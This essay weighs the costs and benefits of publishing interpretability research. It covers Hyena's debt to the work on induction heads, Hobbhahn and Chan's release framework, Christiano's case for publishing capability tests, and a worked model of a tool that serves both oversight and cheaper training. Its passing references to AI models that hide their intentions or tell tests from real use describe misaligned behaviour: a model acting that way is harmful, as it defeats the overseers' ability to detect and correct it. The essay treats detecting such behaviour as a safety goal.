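A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Hyena replaces attention with two cheaper operations. A convolution mixes each position with all the earlier ones, using weights that depend only on how far back they are. A gate then multiplies the result by a number calculated from the text itself. In the definition given by Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, the text goes through several rounds of

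zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t) × Σ hₙ(t − s) zₙ(s)

where t is a position in the text, the sum covers every position s up to t, h holds the convolution's weights and x is the gate. For a text of L tokens, the work grows in proportion to L log L instead of L². The researchers measured Hyena at twice the speed of highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and 100 times on texts of 64,000.

The borrowed idea came from Anthropic, whose researchers in 2022 described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text mentions Leo Szilard and later repeats "Leo", an induction head will predict "Szilard". Hyena's designers built small tests of this kind of ability. They might show a model "b 7, k 2, f 9" and ask what goes with "k". The tests took a few minutes at most on ordinary hardware, according to *Hyena Hierarchy*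 (2023), a blog post by Hazy Research, the Stanford group that helped develop Hyena. The group used them to compare the quality of designs before running larger experiments.

So the designers got a reason to care about recall, and some ways of testing it, from interpretability, but they took the convolutions and gates from earlier work on efficient models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) quotes their acknowledgement that the work would not have been possible without, among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". However, machine learning researchers had used recall tests long before anyone described induction heads, so the designers might have thought of using one anyway.

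A Hyena model with 335 million parameters used 20% less training computation than a transformer to predict text equally well. GPT-3 was more than 500 times as large as this Hyena model. In December 2023, Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* reported that Hyena and similar designs were much worse than transformers at recalling information from earlier in a prompt, the ability that the borrowed tests had measured. A 70-million-parameter model with attention did better at recall than a 1.4-billion-parameter model of the newer kind.

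Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, commented on the case study that, as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had reached the best models. He became less confident after the release of Mamba, a later design in the same line that matched transformers' training efficiency and generated text with much less computation. Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete side effects on capabilities, but he still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

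Some commercial models now combine ordinary attention with layers that need less computation. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) lists Jamba, from AI21 Labs, which has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, and models from MiniMax with a similar ratio. It also reports that designs with no ordinary attention still trailed transformers at retrieving information from long texts. Research on linear attention, one family of these less demanding layers, goes back to 2020, two years before the paper on induction heads, so companies would probably have built hybrids without that paper. Outsiders don't know whether the leading closed models use anything descended from Hyena, because their developers keep the designs secret.

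The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits close study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements, including some from work on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. He was defending interpretability against the claim that it is useless, but people who want to withhold interpretability research could cite the same examples. Much of this work was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, and a publication rule for safety researchers would not have stopped them.

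### Hobbhahn and Chan's framework

Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote the earlier post on acceleration with Räuker, worked with Chan on a procedure for deciding what to release. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), they described three ways such research could help capabilities. It might reveal a better design, inspire others to look for one, or give engineers tools to diagnose models faster. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But they expected the risk to grow as the field improved, because a tool good enough to detect deception would probably be useful to engineers too.

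They suggested choosing how widely to circulate each finding:

- Send a private document to a few trusted people.
- Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where a large share of readers care about alignment.
- Put it on a public preprint server, which academics expect.
- Submit it to a major conference.

A wider audience brings more criticism, more recruits and more academic credit, but also more readers who only want better models. Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default, with the most care for fundamental insights into how networks learn, less for techniques that detect whether a model has learned a concept, and very little for further evidence of a known finding. A few findings will probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a group that has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

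Posting publicly can help a study reach other researchers. One study by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Sharing work only in private circles also tends to leave out newcomers, who may have the most to learn.

Nanda thought people worried too much about publication. He argued in the post that if publishing a result would do harm, its discoverer should probably have worked on something else. Another contributor thought that alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that might also be able to build much more powerful systems. If he is right, researchers can't avoid the dilemma over publishing by choosing safer projects.

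Soares, whose institute had stopped publishing by default in 2018, said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Members would also promise not to use the findings to advance capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. That promise goes further than ordinary restricted sharing, which limits who receives a method but not what they do with it.

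### Christiano's case for telling people what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued for publishing evidence of what existing models can and can't do. He was particularly interested in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He favored publishing the tests, the results and a discussion of strengths and weaknesses, even if this revealed small improvements in how to build an agent.

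Christiano argued that a company that underestimates its own model may guard it too lightly or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can demonstrably do. The engineers who drive progress already know their models well, so other people learn the most from published tests. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

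Part of his reasoning was the overhang argument that he had also used to defend RLHF, here applied to agents. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day in the future, and that a day would be worth about twice as much once systems were very powerful. Measured in present days, the net gain would be

0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

But Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown ranging from 0 to 0.9 days, so the result could be anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The calculation also assumes that people would use the later time well.

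Christiano had encouraged the evaluation group ARC Evals, later called METR, to do the kind of work he wanted published. He acknowledged that his arguments all supported the same conclusion, but said he had backed the work because he already believed them. Some of METR's later results have informed experts. In 2025 interviews, when asked what evidence would change their minds about automated AI research, several AI researchers mentioned METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete.

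His case is strongest for models on sale, because rivals have already seen much of what those models can do. Publishing tests of an unreleased model could cause a new demonstration effect. A laboratory could also accept his argument without publishing a cheaper way to train a model. Even ARC Evals, in its August 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, left out its transcripts and the details of its agents.

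### Safety work that nobody can check

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. If the first two groups had kept their work private, each might have continued to rely on a conclusion that was only partly right. Publication alone isn't enough, though. Lan and colleagues also report that people building medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of interpretability findings because they can't certify that the findings are valid.

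Interpretability research produces software as well as papers, and software improves when many people use it, report faults and fix them. Thirty trusted users will find fewer faults than thousands of strangers would, and are less likely to include a graduate student willing to spend a year making the tool work on a new kind of model.

An outside group that finds a way to detect deception usually can't use it on a leading model without the developer's help. If the group tells only the laboratories it trusts, the other laboratories' models go unprotected, and a catastrophe at any of them would affect everybody. Leake expected OpenAI to use interpretability insights to move towards disaster faster, and would have shared none with it. Someone who thinks OpenAI would also use them to make its models safer might reasonably share them. A company has a commercial reason to adopt anything that makes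 its product more reliable, but less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Laboratories also hold back their own safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Laboratories may have reasons other than fear of acceleration, since writing a paper takes time and a company may want to keep a safety technique that gives it an advantage with customers.

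### What 25 researchers expected

Outsiders would lose much more if laboratories stopped releasing their best models. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and the rest gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for their own use.

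Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They recruited seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into categories. The lead author identified the broader themes without a second person to check them.

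The participants are not a random sample of AI researchers. Even with a random sample, a result of 10 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%. The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, and ten said that a company with limited computing power might gain more by using it for its own research than by serving customers. Six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, including through distillation. On the other side, ten expected financial pressure to force a release, and three doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it held the model back.

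These predictions were about what companies would do with models, so they don't show whether researchers think methods should be secret. If the predictions are right, commercial secrecy may do more than any publication norm to keep outside safety researchers away from the systems they most need to study. Almost all the participants favoured some form of greater transparency.

### When a trusted partner changes

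Supporters of restricted sharing would avoid some of these problems by sharing safety work only with trusted organisations. But a laboratory that chooses those organisations will be judging its own competitors, and a committee of laboratories has the same conflict of interest. An independent body would need to learn enough about each method to judge the risk, so more people could leak it.

Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research. One objected that the company had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Another replied that its interpretability team did not aim to advance them. The critic answered that a company's incentives usually predict a team's behaviour better than the team's intentions do. For restricted sharing, the company is probably the right unit to judge, because a team can hardly promise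 to keep a useful method from colleagues who are training the company's next model.

One of Anthropic's most important commitments was to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that it had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

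If another developer had given Anthropic a cheaper training method in January because of the old pledge, that developer could have stopped sharing new methods in March, but it couldn't have taken back the one Anthropic's engineers had already learned. It also isn't obvious that the developer should have stopped, since Bostrom points out that a leader who pauses may hand the lead to someone less careful. Some partners would have seen the new policy as a sensible correction and others as a broken promise. A group with no agreed rule for expelling members would have had to settle that disagreement while still sharing methods.

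Changes like this become likely as a group grows. If each of four partners has a 10% chance each year of abandoning the commitment that got it onto the list, the chance that at least one does so within three years is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Staff also leave. If 2% leave each month, about 19 of the 50 people who know a method will have left within two years, and one of them may found a company that nobody has vetted.

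A written agreement could help by limiting what recipients may do with a method and requiring them to warn the other parties before they weaken a safety commitment. It would do little to stop a recipient from secretly using the method to train a more capable model, because outsiders would have trouble proving it.

### One method with two uses

Suppose a laboratory develops a tool that traces which parts of a model produce each answer. Overseers can use it to catch a model that is hiding its intentions, and engineers can use the same information to remove wasted work and cut the cost of a training run by a third. The laboratory can't explain either use without revealing the other.

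Assume that there are five leading developers: the discoverer, two partners it considers careful and two rivals it doesn't. Ten people at the discoverer know the method. Sharing it with the partners would add ten people at each, and every person has a 0.5% chance a month of leaking it to the rivals. Without a leak, the rivals would find the method themselves after six months. Using these invented figures, the earlier head-start formula gives the following averages for the first six months, with each developer's months added together:

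| Choice | Months of better oversight at careful developers | Months of cheaper training at rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 18 | 12 |
| Publish after three months | 12 | 6.4 |
| Share with the two partners | 18 | 4.1 |
| Withhold | 6 | 1.6 |

The rivals might use the tool for oversight too. Let q be the share of the time they do so, and let w be the number of months of better oversight needed to make up for one month of cheaper training at a rival. The value of each choice is then

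careful developers' oversight + (q − w) × rivals' months

If the rivals use the tool for oversight half the time and w is 2, sharing scores 11.9, withholding 3.6, delaying 2.4 and publishing 0.

Publishing is better than sharing only if q is greater than w, so the decision to publish depends on how much the less careful developers would use the tool for safety. The value of a delay depends mainly on how soon they would find the method themselves. If they needed only two months, the third month of a three-month delay would keep the method only from the partners.

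Whether to share depends mainly on how much the partners add to the risk of a leak. Here the twenty extra people give rivals about 2.5 more months of cheaper training, while the partners gain 12 months of better oversight. Whether to withhold depends on how much of the safety benefit the discoverer can get alone. A laboratory with the most dangerous model might get most of it, but a small nonprofit with no model of its own would get none. Rivals who later found the cheaper training method might never notice that it could also help with oversight.

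Sharing scores well in this example partly because both partners remain careful. If one of them used the method from the start only to make training cheaper, the value of sharing would fall from 11.9 to −6.1, well below the value of withholding. The figures also depend on the tool detecting deception as reliably as its inventors believe. If it misses some cases, developers who trust it may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Outside researchers could look for that flaw only if the laboratory published the method, and the table does not include this benefit of publication.
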